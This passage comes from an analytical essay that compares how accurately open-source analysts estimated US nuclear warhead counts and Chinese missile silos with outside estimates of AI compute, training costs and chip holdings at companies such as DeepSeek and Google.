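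Their estimates stayed close afterwards. A few years later an official said the stockpile had fallen 87% from its peak of 31,255, which would have left 4,063. This was so far from the analysts' estimate of 4,650 that they asked him to check, and he corrected the figure to about 85%, or 4,688, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *(Still) Secret US Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Reduced*. The estimate may not have been within 38 warheads of the true number, though. If the official had rounded to the nearest percentage point, the true number could have been anywhere from about 4,530 to 4,840.

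The Federation of American Scientists' *America's Nuclear Weapons Arsenal 2024* (2024) put the US stockpile at 3,708 warheads. In July 2024 the government gave a figure of 3,748 for September 2023. The previous official figure, released in 2021, was 3,713, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Declassified NNSA report shows a few more weapons in stockpile* (2024). Repeating that figure would have given an error of 35 warheads, slightly smaller than the Federation's error of 40.

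An old estimate stays accurate for longer when the quantity changes slowly. Between 2009 and 2023 the stockpile shrank by about 2% a year, so a figure from two years earlier was usually good enough. Epoch AI expects the computing capacity of Google's site in Omaha to grow by a factor of 4.5 in little more than two years, so an old figure there could be off by several hundred percent.

Analysts of AI also lack the other advantages that nuclear analysts have. Arms treaties limit deployed weapons and let each side inspect the other's, but no treaty makes companies count their models or training runs. A technology company can report its research spending as one total, while military budgets list individual weapons programmes. Warheads also need missiles, bunkers and guards, whereas a company can copy a model's weights in minutes. Chips are the closest equivalent in AI to these physical objects,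 so nuclear analysts' methods should work better for counting chips than for estimating what a company has learned to do with them.

### China's missile fields

Kristensen and his colleagues also found a training area of 1,000 square kilometres that the Chinese government had not announced. They located it by matching satellite images with a short clip of a military exercise on Chinese state television. Some of the missile silos under construction there had inflatable domes over them, like those that cover tennis courts in winter. The domes protected the sites from desert weather and hid them from satellites, but they were so distinctive that researchers could find more silos by looking for domes.

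Within about a month in 2021, analysts at several organisations found three fields elsewhere in northern China with room for 320 missile silos. The United States had 450 silos, and Russia had fewer than half as many as China was building. US Strategic Command soon confirmed the finds. The analysts had no security clearances and relied on images from companies such as Planet. Korda, who found one of the fields, says such images can cost more than an individual researcher can afford.

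The analysts were the first to tell the public about the sites, but the US government probably already knew. Good Authority argues that Strategic Command had most likely known for a long time, since the government has much better satellites. Washington may have kept quiet to protect its methods, or to avoid public pressure for a harder line against China. Once the images were in the news, it could confirm them without revealing what its own satellites could see. The argument is plausible, but no dated American assessment is public, so nobody can say how much earlier the government knew.

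The images were good evidence of where the silos were and how many China was building, but much weaker evidence of how many would hold missiles. The nuclear analyst James Acton suggested that China might be playing a shell game, moving missiles among a larger number of silos so that an enemy could not tell which ones to attack. Some analysts thought China wanted outsiders to find the sites. An analyst who counts cooling towers at a data centre has the same difficulty working out what is inside.

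### When AI companies reveal a number

AI companies rarely publish a number that outsiders have already estimated, so it is much harder to test outside estimates against their disclosures. The table lists two of Epoch AI's estimates, for R1's chip time and for a Google building in Omaha, alongside the warhead counts.

| Quantity | Outside estimate | Official or company figure | Estimate divided by figure |
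|---|---|---|---|
| US warheads, 2009 | 5,200 | 5,113 | 1.02 |
| US warheads, a few years later | 4,650 | about 4,688 | 0.99 |
| US warheads, 2023 | 3,708 | 3,748 | 0.99 |
| Cooling at one Google building | 210.5 MW | 212 MW | 0.99 |
| Cost of training R1 | $1 million | $294,000 | 3.4 |

The Omaha result is one of the best matches, so it overstates the method's accuracy. The R1 error is large by comparison, but an estimate of a hidden training process can require several guesses, and their errors multiply. Three guesses that are each too high by a factor of 1.5 give a result that is too high by a factor of 3.4.

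People often compare two other figures about DeepSeek, but one covers a single training run and the other covers the company's total supply of chips. DeepSeek said it trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had access to at least 20,000 chips of the same generation, half of them the more restricted H100s, according to CSET. That is almost ten times as many, but both figures could be right, because DeepSeek could have used about a tenth of its chips to train V3 and the rest for experiments and customers. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* repeated reports of tens of thousands of restricted chips but added no independent count. Testing Patel's estimate would require DeepSeek's purchase records or a total from the company.

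The disclosures of late 2026 are of limited help here. Anthropic's prospectus can correct outside guesses about the company's finances, and the errors would be easy to express as ratios. But there are no earlier outside estimates to compare with its best-known research figures, which are about how much code Claude writes. Those figures also don't cover the size of a model or the computing power used to train it.

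Jared Kaplan's December statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations is a little more useful. If he was counting all stages of training, estimates that put most of those models above that level were too high. The statement is almost no help in checking an estimate that put them all at a tenth of that level, because the true figures could still be well above or below it.

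### Matching the source to the question

Open sources did best on things that are large, slow to change or already released. They gave good counts of warheads and silos, and they contained most of what an expert needed to take DeepSeek seriously before R1. They were much weaker on how a company had used its chips, and Stamos could not determine from any public trace whether China had better models in private.

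Costlier sources may be better at answering those questions, but none of these cases properly tests that for AI. The closest is OpenAI's forecast to US officials, which drew on inside knowledge and got the date right but the competitor wrong. The warnings before the invasion of Ukraine show that secret intelligence can reveal what a government is about to do, but an invasion plan is a different kind of secret from a new way to train a model. In the forecasting study, people with access to secrets did about as well as volunteers when both used a market, but the questions were about world politics, so the result may have little bearing on AI.
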